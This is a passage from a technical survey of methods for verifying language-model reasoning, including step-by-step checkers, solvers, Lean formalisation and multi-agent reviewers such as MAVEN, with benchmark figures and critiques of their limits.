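| Qwen2.5-7B, whole solution | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Graph of Verification | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole solution | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Graph of Verification | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

Checking each addition separately raised the larger model's score from 49.5 to 98.1 with 8 inputs. With 2 inputs there is only one addition to check, and the methods scored about the same for this model.

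Some of the improvement may come from longer calculations. Fang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 150 tokens per triangle in the whole-solution check and about 2,800 in the step-by-step check. The total cost for 500 triangles rose from $0.14 to $1.33. No run had the whole-solution verifier write out a similar amount of working, so the experiment does not separate the effect of splitting up the task from the effect of longer calculations.

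The task is also unusually favourable to step-by-step checking. The verifier receives only one equation at a time, which is enough because every inserted error is a wrong sum. It would miss a number copied incorrectly from the row above. A calculator could check the same equations exactly, so the result is mainly useful for showing that a model can fail at easy checks when it has to do many at once.

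### Solutions written in ordinary prose

The second experiment uses *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first wrong step in each solution. They kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. They asked only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as errors. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong results.

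A wrong step appeared in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, and in 32.2% of those for OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

One GSM8K solution calculates the cost of snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. It counts one pair per leg, which gives 24 pairs and a total of $288, but a pair covers two legs, so the correct cost is $144. A model approved every paragraph when it read the whole solution, but rejected the paragraph about the pairs when it checked the solution using Graph of Verification.

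For this experiment, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a unit and supplied all earlier paragraphs as context. They did not extract dependencies, so the graph was a line of paragraphs. The results are evidence for checking one paragraph at a time, but they don't show any benefit from knowing which steps depend on which.

The table gives results in percent for the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions. All four verifiers are models from 2024.

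| Model | Method | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole solution | 46.0 | 25.4 | 32.7 |
| | Graph of Verification | 74.9 | 30.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole solution | 90.0 | 22.4 | 35.9 |
| | Graph of Verification | 79.9 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Whole solution | 88.5 | 33.7 | 48.9 |
| | Graph of Verification | 84.0 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
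| Llama 3.3-70B | Whole solution | 90.0 | 30.9 | 46.0 |
| | Graph of Verification | 64.6 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

Qwen2.5-32B gained the most, from 35.9 to 65.2. (The paper's text gives 62.2 instead of 65.2, but 62.2 is the 72B model's score in its table.) Llama 3.3-70B found many more errors, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 90.0% to 64.6%. The smallest model instead accepted more correct solutions than before, because it had raised so many false alarms when reading whole solutions.

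More computation alone does not explain these gains. Zheng and colleagues also had the models judge each whole solution eight times and took a majority vote. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B scored 40.0 on OlympiadBench, far below the 65.2 it scored with step-by-step checking. The gap was smaller for the 72B model, which scored 54.6 with voting and 62.2 with step-by-step checking. On the GSM8K solutions, the step-by-step method used 3.6 times as much computation as a single reading, which is less than eight readings would use.

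Using a better model made a bigger difference than using a better procedure. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.2 on the same olympiad set in 2024 by reading each whole solution once, and no model in the Graph of Verification experiments came close. Step-by-step checking helps models that are easily distracted, but Fang and colleagues did not test it on a reasoning model like o1-mini, which may already check solutions carefully without it.

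With Qwen2.5-32B, Graph of Verification also outperformed PARC, scoring 78.1 to PARC's 70.0 on GSM8K and 72.7 to 66.5 on MATH. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap to PARC's fragile extraction of premises. Mukherjee and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on that explanation, because replacing the extracted premises with the reference ones barely changed accuracy. For Llama 3.1-70B on GSM8K, it went from 81.9% to 81.5%. The two methods also differ in their prompts and in the size of the unit they check, and either difference could explain the gap.

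### How false alarms add up

A step-by-step verifier rejects a correct solution if it wrongly rejects even one step. If it wrongly rejects a share f of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, a correct solution with n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A triangle with 8 inputs has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 additions. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct additions, a correct triangle passes 0.98²⁸, or about 57%, of the time.

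| Correct steps wrongly rejected | 10 steps | 28 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 75% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 57% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 24% | 1% |

False alarms can also hide real errors, because the check stops at the first rejection. The check can find an error in the last addition of that triangle only if the previous 27 additions pass, which happens 58% of the time at a 2% false-alarm rate.

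How often a rejection is mistaken depends on how many solutions are wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 triangles contain an error and the verifier rejects all 10. It would also reject about 39 of the 90 correct ones, so about four out of five rejections would be mistaken. The same verifier would look much more reliable in the experiments, where about half the triangles contained an error.

Qwen2.5-72B's published F1 score of 98.1 on the largest triangles implies that it wrongly rejected at most about 0.14% of correct additions. Other models may be less dependable. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Graph of Verification on the same task with Llama 3.3-70B. The F1 score fell from 99.4 with 2 inputs to 90.6, 72.3 and then 46.6 with 8 inputs.

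A steady rate of false alarms would produce almost the same decline. If a verifier caught every real error but wrongly rejected 3.5% of correct additions, its scores would be about 98, 87, 69 and 48. Wang and colleagues relate the decline to the growing distance between an error and the point where it becomes noticeable. That explanation fits this task poorly, because a wrong sum is visible in its own equation. But they report only F1 for the triangles, so missed errors may also have contributed.

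On prose solutions, difficulty seems to reduce acceptance of correct solutions more than length does. Llama 3.3-70B accepted 92.2% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 64.6% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% per step on the easier set and 5% on the harder one. If the rate had stayed at 1.6%, the extra steps would have reduced acceptance only to about 87%.

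Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification, because a model is likely to raise several on a confusing solution and none on a simple one. At the same average rate of false alarms, this clustering lets more correct solutions through than the formula predicts. But it also makes repeated checks less useful, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. When Ling and colleagues took a majority vote over verdicts on each step of simple arithmetic problems, going from one verdict to ten raised the share of sound solutions accepted from 86% to 92%. If the mistakes had been independent, the vote would have removed almost all of them.

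False alarms also affect checks of a graph's structure. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba (2026) found that a language model caught nearly all the structural defects inserted into argument graphs, but also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs. The model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs.

### Where an error begins

Stopping at the first rejected step assumes that the error began there. Wang and colleagues point out that an early mistake can look reasonable to a verifier that sees only what came before it. In a medical case, for example, a wrong diagnosis may fit the symptoms mentioned so far, and the error may become clear only when a later step recommends a treatment. Graph of Verification makes such a mistake harder to recover from because its prompt presents all earlier paragraphs to the verifier as correct.

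Their alternative, called PRO, also checks whether each step is a sound basis for the next. If a step follows from the earlier text but does not support the next step, the system divides both steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. A language model then lists at most five possible origins of the inconsistency. The system rewrites each one in turn, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

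On medical reasoning with inserted errors, Qwen2.5-32B found 40% of first errors with PRO, compared with 28% with Graph of Verification, but it accepted fewer correct solutions (71% compared with 82%). On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where the errors arose naturally, it found 68% of first errors with either method. Looking ahead appears to help when mistakes are plausible in context, although it causes more false alarms.

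Models trained to reason at length backtrack, which also makes it harder to check their reasoning step by step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced the premises of each step in such models' output and found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. A verifier that stops at the first wrong step would reject many traces for errors in reasoning that the model later abandoned.

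With a graph, the verifier can avoid this problem by starting at the final answer, following the arrows backwards and checking only the steps that the answer depends on. Graph of Verification instead checks every node in order until one fails. Tracing back from the answer would also reduce false alarms, since there are fewer steps to check, but if the graph omits a true dependency, the verifier may skip the step that contains the error.

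### Finding the first error with newer models

Several later tests use harder problems and stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof rather than a single number. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of 2025. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

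In October 2025, GPT-5 scored highest at finding the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.3. Llama 3.3-70B, which had averaged 58.0 across ProcessBench in 2024, scored 2.5. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Verifiers can therefore miss errors as well as raise false alarms, since a model that can't follow a proof is likely to approve it.

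The clearest results for models released in 2026 come from a different task. *CatchBench* (2026) gives language models the records of failed runs by AI agents and tests whether they can identify the step that caused each failure. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45.2% of the runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. The best method that used only the structure of the run, without a language model reading its content, scored 21.1%.

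These figures are not comparable with the mathematics scores. An agent's record contains tool calls and their results as well as reasoning, and the test shortened every step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed the evidence of a mistake. All the runs had failed, so the test does not measure how often the models would object to a successful one. The results do suggest that in the summer of 2026 leading models still struggled to find the decisive step in a long record.

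A score for locating errors also needs a baseline, because errors are not spread evenly. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of records from AI systems doing scientific work, contains 116 runs with at least one error. In 68.1% of them, the first error was in the first step. A program that always chose that step would score 68.1% without reading the runs, while a random guess would score about 7%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that a large proportion of the errors in ProcessBench came early in the solution.

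Researchers who use a model to locate errors sometimes give it a reference solution, which a verifier checking new problems would not have. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 receives the reference solution and the correct answer when it looks for the earliest wrong step in a solution. Zheng and colleagues gave their human annotators the same help after finding that even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem.

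## Checks by program and by solver

A language model that checks reasoning sometimes errs on questions that an ordinary program could answer exactly, such as the sums in the number triangles. Other questions have no exact test, so the designer of a verifier has to decide whether a program, a solver, a model or a person should check each property of a graph.

### Which properties have an exact test

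Bąba and Chudziak sort the properties of an argument graph into three kinds. Structural properties concern the format: each node has its required fields, no two nodes share an identifier, every arrow leads to a node that exists, and the arrows form no cycle. Semantic properties follow from the rules of the formal language behind the graph. They call everything else "subsymbolic", including whether the graph matches the text it came from. In the pens problem, the division looks like this:

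| Question about the pens graph | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Do all arrows lead to existing nodes, without cycles? | A program that walks through the graph |
| Is 12 × 3 equal to 36? | A program that does the arithmetic |
| Does "30 left" follow from "36 pens" and "6 given away"? | A solver, once the statements are formulas |
| Does the problem mention 3 boxes, and does giving pens away mean subtracting them? | A reader, human or model |

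A solver is a program that looks for values that make every formula in a set true. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the system gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. For the pens, the premises are total = 36, given = 6 and left = total − given, and the negated conclusion is left ≠ 30. No values satisfy all four formulas, so left = 30 follows from the premises. This result is exact, but it applies only to the formulas, so it can't reveal whether the problem was misread when they were written.

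A program can do a little of the checking for the reader. Bąba and Chudziak's validator confirms that the text of each statement occurs in the source, so it would catch an invented quotation. It can't check whether the graph uses the quotation in the right sense.

Bąba and Chudziak propose starting with exact checks that take little compute. Every graph would go to the validator, and those that pass would go to a solver. A language model would then review only what neither can decide, several models would debate a case only when the system is uncertain, and a person would settle whatever remains. The solver would calculate whether the graph's main claim survives the arguments against it, and a defeated claim would go to the model reviewer with a warning. This calculation would be used to look for faults in the graph, whereas Freedman and colleagues use a similar one to reach a verdict on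 a claim.

### An exact validator against an LLM reviewer

To test the first layer, Bąba and Chudziak took 112 short texts for which human annotators had drawn complete argument graphs. They made 404 versions of these graphs, each with one defect. A validator and an LLM reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then looked for the defects. The reviewer judged every graph three times.

| Injected defect | Faulty graphs | Caught at least once | Caught all three times |
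|---|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference to a missing node | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The validator caught all 404 because its rules define these defects, so the experiment mainly tests the reviewer, which caught nearly all of them. The reviewer was less reliable on the 112 original graphs. It objected to 11 of them (9.8%) and gave different verdicts on 6.2% when it received the same graph again. Its median check took 2,758 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for the validator.

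Many of the false alarms came from the reviewer misreading exceptions, which are premises that block an argument if they are true. The reviewer sometimes read an exception as support for the argument and reported that the argument defeated itself, although its prompt explained the convention. It objected to 13.8% of the graphs with exceptions and 5.6% of the others. In a system that sends rejected graphs back for revision, such an objection could make a correct graph worse.

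The 9.8% leaves out most of the reviewer's objections because Bąba and Chudziak counted only those about fields with a reliable human answer. Of the 261 objections, 218 concerned the argument scheme, a label for the type of argument. The annotators had not supplied schemes, so Bąba and Chudziak had filled in that field mechanically, and the objections to it were largely correct.

The scheme field also had errors that neither verifier could catch. In another test, the same model labeled all 112 graphs. It always used permitted values in the three fields that had a fixed list of them. The scheme field accepted any text, with an informal instruction to use a standard set of schemes. In 24 graphs, the model entered something that is not a scheme, such as "undercutter_argument", which is a kind of attack. The validator had no list to check the value against, and the reviewer had no criterion for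 rejecting it. With a list, the validator could catch these errors by a simple lookup, but someone would still have to judge whether a permitted scheme fits the argument.

The study covers one collection of texts, one graph format and one reviewer model. The graphs have only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier evidence that language models get worse at graph problems as graphs grow. Artificial defects don't show how often a generator makes such mistakes by itself. Bąba and Chudziak proposed the solver layer but did not build it, so its benefits are a prediction.

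### How VeryTrace compiles a trace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) divide the work in a similar way in *VeryTrace*. Their system turns a model's written reasoning into something close to a computer program, runs the parts it can, and sends the rest to a language model.

The translation has two stages. First, a model reads only the problem and lists the initial facts, assumptions and constraints. Some constraints must hold throughout, such as "the robot never enters cell (2, 3)", and others only at the end, such as "the robot reaches the target". In a second call, a model receives the problem, this list and the written reasoning, and produces the formal trace.

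The formal trace keeps a state, which is a table of variables and their current values. Each step takes the current state and some premises, and produces a new state and a claim. If sₜ is the state before step t, Pₜ the premises and φₜ₊₁ the new claim, then a step σₜ has the form:

σₜ(type, sₜ, Pₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁)

For the pens problem, the first state might contain per_box = 12, boxes = 3 and given = 6. A "compute" step would then contain the expression total = per_box × boxes, the claimed value, 36, and references to the two facts it uses. The verifier evaluates the expression and compares the result with the claimed value, so a trace claiming 34 would fail at this step. The other step types are "assume", which brings in a premise from the problem, "deduce", which draws an inference by a named rule, and "conclude". One deduction rule, "direct deduction", covers inferences that fit no other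 rule.

| What the verifier checks | What decides |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present, and steps cite only earlier claims | Program |
| Calculations give the claimed values | Program |
| Constraints hold, if they are written as expressions | Program |
| Constraints hold, if they are in ordinary language | Language model |
| Assumptions fit the problem, and deductions follow | Language model |
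| The final answer follows from the claims | Language model |

A trace passes only if every check passes. Otherwise, the system sends the original model the failed step and the reason it failed, and the model revises its reasoning. This repeats for at most five rounds.

Zhong and colleagues separated the two stages of translation because a translator that sees flawed reasoning may adjust the problem to suit it, for example by leaving out a constraint that the reasoning violates. Their second-stage prompt partly undoes this protection because it includes an instruction to add any assumption that the written reasoning introduces. An unjustified assumption can therefore enter the list the verifier later checks it against. In tests, two stages did better than one on robot planning (94.7% against 88.4%), changed the score by one problem on a mathematics competition, and slightly lowered accuracy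 on family relationships.

### What the program checks contributed

The main results for VeryTrace cover 30 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME 2025, 300 tasks in which a robot must cross a grid with obstacles, and CLUTRR, a set of stories from which the model must infer how two people are related. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its own answer. In Natural Program, the method of Ling and colleagues, each step cites its premises.

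| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The planning result is the most convincing. On AIME, VeryTrace solved two more problems than were solved without verification, and on CLUTRR it did no better than Chain-of-Verification. Zhong and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR leaves little for a program to check. A program handled 80.7% of the calculation checks on AIME, but only 2.8% on CLUTRR.

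Two weaker models improved even more in some tests. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, went from 8.7% to 36.3% on planning. But VeryTrace used the stronger Qwen model for all its translation and auditing, so part of that gain may come from the stronger model's output. The comparison is fairer for the Qwen reasoning model, which did everything itself under each method.

Zhong and colleagues also tested having a language model check constraints and calculations instead of the program. On AIME, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no verification. On planning, success averaged about 87% across the three grid sizes, compared with 90% for the full system in that test and 60% without verification. Most of the improvement in planning therefore came from the structured format and the chance to revise. The program's exact checks raised success by 7 percentage points on medium grids and 5 on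 large ones, but made no difference on small ones.

VeryTrace's overall verdict can be wrong even though its arithmetic is exact. On GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Each verdict also depends on the language model's audits and on the translation, which can hide an error by correcting it.

### Translation into logic

A solver can handle some of the deductions that VeryTrace leaves to a model, if they are first translated into logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate them into first-order logic and a solver called Z3 to check them. First-order logic can express relations between things and statements about "all" or "some" of them.

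In their main example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the rules cover children under 21 who live with a parent. One step of the reasoning states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which becomes:

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

Z3 first tests whether this contradicts what the system has already established, and then whether it follows. It does neither, because no formula yet connects a person's age with their year of birth. The system therefore asks a language model for a missing premise, and gets the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

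for all x and y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows, and the system adds both formulas to its list of established statements. If it finds no adequate premise, it marks the step as "ungrounded". The other possible faults are "contradiction" and "untranslatable". A second language model can also judge whether each added premise is acceptable, because a solver would accept "the sky is purple" just as it accepts the rule about ages.

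The example also shows that a formula can omit something its reader assumes. As printed, the rule about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, so a step that put Charlie's age at 15 or below would not contradict it, although Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction. A person knows that someone born in 2005 turns 18 in 2023, but the formulas set no minimum age. The false step would fail only if the system could not find a premise to support it.

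The table gives the results, in percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

Passing the check was a useful sign of a correct answer on the artificial problems, where the language is close to logic. On biomedical questions it was a weak sign, since answers that passed were right only about 3 percentage points more often than answers in general. Most correct answers failed the check. In tax law, 80% of all answers were correct, but only 13% were both correct and passed.

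When Feng and colleagues switched off the step that generates the added premises, the share of traces that passed fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%. So when a trace passes, the solver has usually shown that it follows from the problem plus assumptions that a language model supplied.

Feng and colleagues also let the model revise traces that had failed. On ProofWriter, the share of traces that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, more traces passed and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The feedback mostly helped the model write reasoning that the system could verify, and had much less effect on accuracy.

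### What it means when a solver rejects a step

When a solver rejects a step, the reasoning may still be sound. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 human-written derivations for logic problems, in which each step names the premises it uses. A language model translated the steps into logic, and Z3 tested whether each one followed from the premises it named. Of the 1,305 steps that reached this test, 230 failed.

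Ansari and Liza then tested the 230 failures against all the premises in the problem, and 191 passed. One derivation, for example, concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments, but cited only the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships and not the one stating that he was a German politician. A person had to examine the remaining 39 steps. The human reasoning was wrong in 21, the translation in 11 and the dataset's formulas in 7. Mistaken reasoning accounted for only about 9% of the solver's rejections.

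The formulas that came with the dataset were a larger problem. Of the 763 problems that had a true-or-false label and formulas a program could read, 354 had formulas that did not support the label. Ansari and Liza set these aside before the main test, so the results above cover only problems whose formulas supported the label.

A pass can be mistaken too. Ansari and Liza checked the translations of 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed, and judged 46 accurate. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. A step can also pass because its premises contradict each other. If they include both boxes = 3 and boxes = 4, no values satisfy them, so the solver still finds no solution when the negation of the conclusion is added, and the step passes whatever it concludes. Ansari and Liza therefore test premises for consistency, as do Feng and colleagues.

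### Where a formal proof stops

Mathematicians who want a stronger guarantee can write the whole argument in a proof language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every inference in a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems, which have no answer key. Its checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the supplied statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel again in a separate, protected environment. These conditions block tricks such as redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial.

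The checker certifies the statement in Lean, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. For the statements that an AI pipeline had translated, Bloom checked this by reading each one himself. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a problem from an earlier project that used the word "density" without specifying which of several definitions it meant. An AI agent disproved the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. Both proofs can be valid, but a reader can't tell from either one which version the original author meant.

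Mistranslation can also make AI systems look better at mathematics than they are. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used set of 488 competition problems. An automated judge translated each Lean statement back into English and used a language model to compare it with the original. On the test problems, the judge approved 97.5% of the translations by a model called Herald, while human experts approved 62.7%. For Kimina, a better translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

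Ospanov and colleagues then combined Kimina's translations with a strong proof-writing model. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score dropped to 49.2% when they gave no credit for proving a greatly simplified version. Much of the gap came from errors and simplifications in the benchmark. After they corrected its English and Lean statements, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

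Some mismatches are hard to spot because the formal statement is well formed and provable. A small change can alter the meaning: "for every number there is a larger one" is true and "there is a number larger than every number" is false, but their formulas differ only in the order of two terms. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) built a set of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements to test how well checks detect such changes. (A formal statement is called "faithful" in this field if it matches its source.) Checking that Lean could read the statement caught 41.2% of the altered ones, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%.

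Their own method caught 89.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. It derives test statements from the English text, then uses Lean to check which of them imply the formal statement and which follow from it. If the translation is accurate, these implications should match the expected ones. The method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a language model also writes the test statements and translates them into Lean. They also evaluated the method on their own benchmark, which contains kinds of error it was designed to find.

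Other systems use a language model in the same role. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses one to score whether a Lean statement preserves details such as the direction of an implication and the objects involved. *Fyan* (2026) divides the comparison into smaller parts and adds some fixed rules. This costs an estimated 0.15 yuan per statement, about 20 times as much as asking a model directly.

Even an accurate translation can state the wrong problem if the source text is faulty. In November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on a forum for Lean users, that an AI system called Aristotle had proved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. The proof was valid, but Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution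 to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key condition when he stated the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result.

When the person who wrote the argument is available, a system can ask them whether the translation is right. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this with university students. The system translates a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and displays the formal version of each step in ordinary language beside what the student wrote. A student who sees that the system has misread a step knows to distrust the verdict on it. Guo and colleagues also instruct the translating model to follow the student's argument without silently repairing it. But language models write both the translation and the description, so a student who doesn't know Lean still has to trust that the description matches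 the code.

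## Several agents as checkers

Almost every verifier described so far relies on language models for some of its decisions, and these models make mistakes. One remedy is to have several agents check the same work. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes and on what the system does when they disagree.

### Four ways to arrange the agents

In the simplest arrangement, several agents solve the problem separately and a selector picks one answer. Self-consistency picks by majority vote, while Theorem-of-Thought scores three traces and keeps the most coherent one. The agents don't have access to each other's work, so one agent's error can't spread to the rest.

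In another arrangement, a critic looks for faults in a solver's solution, and the solver revises it. VeryTrace works roughly this way, since it returns a failed step to the model with the reason it failed.

In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may change its own. After a few rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of this method. They count a system as a debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can oppose each other over several rounds, which excludes one-way feedback from a critic. In most of the systems, every agent reads every other agent's full answer, and the debate ends with a vote. They found that researchers usually adopt this design by convention, without comparing it with alternatives. A debate system also combines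 about a dozen design choices, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a difference between two studies.

In the last arrangement, each agent has a fixed role and all the agents share a workspace, often called a blackboard. One agent might only raise objections and another only check facts. Each reads what it needs from the workspace and adds its result.

### How MAVEN checks a draft

*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for answering questions in prose. (This is not the Yao of Tree of Thoughts.) Every role uses the same language model, with different instructions. The workspace holds the question, a plan, the current draft, the claims checked so far and the record of past decisions. The draft is ordinary text, so nothing marks which claims depend on which.

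1. A Router estimates how many reasoning steps the question needs. If it needs two or fewer, the system takes a shorter path that skips the full process.
2. Five Fast Proposers each give a quick answer, a one-sentence reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. A Planner uses these to write a plan that includes points to verify.
3. A Multi-Proposer writes three drafts: a general one, one that looks for risks and one that relies on numbers. A Synthesizer merges them.
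4. The Skeptic picks out claims in the draft and writes a question about each. It may ask for evidence, point to a contradiction, question a cause or challenge a core assumption.
5. The Responder defends the draft.
6. The Researcher checks the disputed claims separately, compares its findings with the Responder's defence and writes an evidence report. Its findings go into a cache that survives even if the system discards the plan.
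7. The Judge scores the draft for accuracy, logic, completeness and neutrality. To pass, the draft needs a weighted average of 4.2 and an accuracy score of 4.0. The Judge accepts the draft, rejects it for revision or asks for a new plan.
8. After at most three rounds, a Stylist polishes the wording.

The Researcher has no search engine or documents. Like the Responder, it relies on what the model learned in training, so an error in that knowledge can get past both. As tested, the system can't check claims against any outside source. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add web search.

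The roles are also less separate than the design suggests. Yao and colleagues state that no single agent should both write and verify claims, but the Judge's instructions tell it to write an improved draft and then score it. The five Fast Proposers share one prompt and run at temperature zero, which removes random variation, so they should give nearly identical answers. The system still treats their agreement as a sign that the question is easy.

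In a published example, the question is whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods (small crustaceans such as woodlice). The first draft's answer, yes, is correct. The Skeptic asks for the biochemistry of an aquarium's nitrogen cycle, the Researcher supplies it, and the Judge rejects the draft because it lacks this detail. The revised draft keeps the same answer but adds technical claims about bacteria whose only source is the model's memory.

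### How MAVEN's reasoning quality was scored

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the explanations from 1 to 100 on causal depth, factual accuracy, completeness and structure. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, MAVEN raised the causal-depth score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 82.91 to 92.92.

The scoring instructions give elaborate answers higher scores. The structure score starts at 50 and adds 15 points for clear organisation, 15 for technical parameters, 10 for unusual cases and 10 for details such as numbers or industry standards. MAVEN tells one drafter to use numbers and another to explore risks, so it requests much of what earns these points. A short, correct explanation would score poorly. The instructions also mention "UHV equipment" and maintenance procedures, which are unrelated to the four benchmarks and may come from an earlier project on electrical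 engineering.

Yao and colleagues also ran a blind test in which five doctoral students compared five systems' answers to 50 questions per benchmark. The students chose MAVEN's answers most often, which is evidence that readers prefer its explanations. But the students used the same four criteria, and nobody checked each step against its premises or a source.

Accuracy improved much less than the quality scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 300 questions from each benchmark.

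| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | MAVEN, one round | MAVEN, up to three rounds | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 95.67 | 93.33 | 96.33 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 85.67 | 87.00 | 90.00 | 92.33 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 96.33 | 97.33 | 98.33 | 98.33 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no) | 81.33 | 76.67 | 82.00 | 85.67 |

Across all 1,200 questions, MAVEN answered 23 more correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2 did alone, and 13 of those were in TruthfulQA. On OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, MAVEN with a single round did worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, so part of the improvement from later rounds was recovering accuracy lost in the earlier stages.

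MAVEN used an average of 44,800 tokens per question on StrategyQA and answered two more questions correctly out of 300. It used 10,600 on HaluEval, where the Router sent 96.3% of questions down the shorter path. Yao and colleagues compare MAVEN with several other multi-agent systems, but not with a majority vote among copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 that uses the same number of tokens. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the gains come from the roles or from more computation.

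### When extra checkers help

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checkers misses 30% of errors and objects to 10% of correct graphs. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3³ = 2.7%.

Now suppose every checker misses the same 20% of errors. To keep its overall miss rate at 30%, each must also miss 12.5% of the remaining errors, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If the checkers miss those remaining errors independently, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

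False alarms add up across checkers as they do across steps. If any objection blocks a graph and the checkers' false alarms are independent, a correct graph gets through only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the system blocks 27% of correct graphs. Other rules for combining the verdicts give different results:

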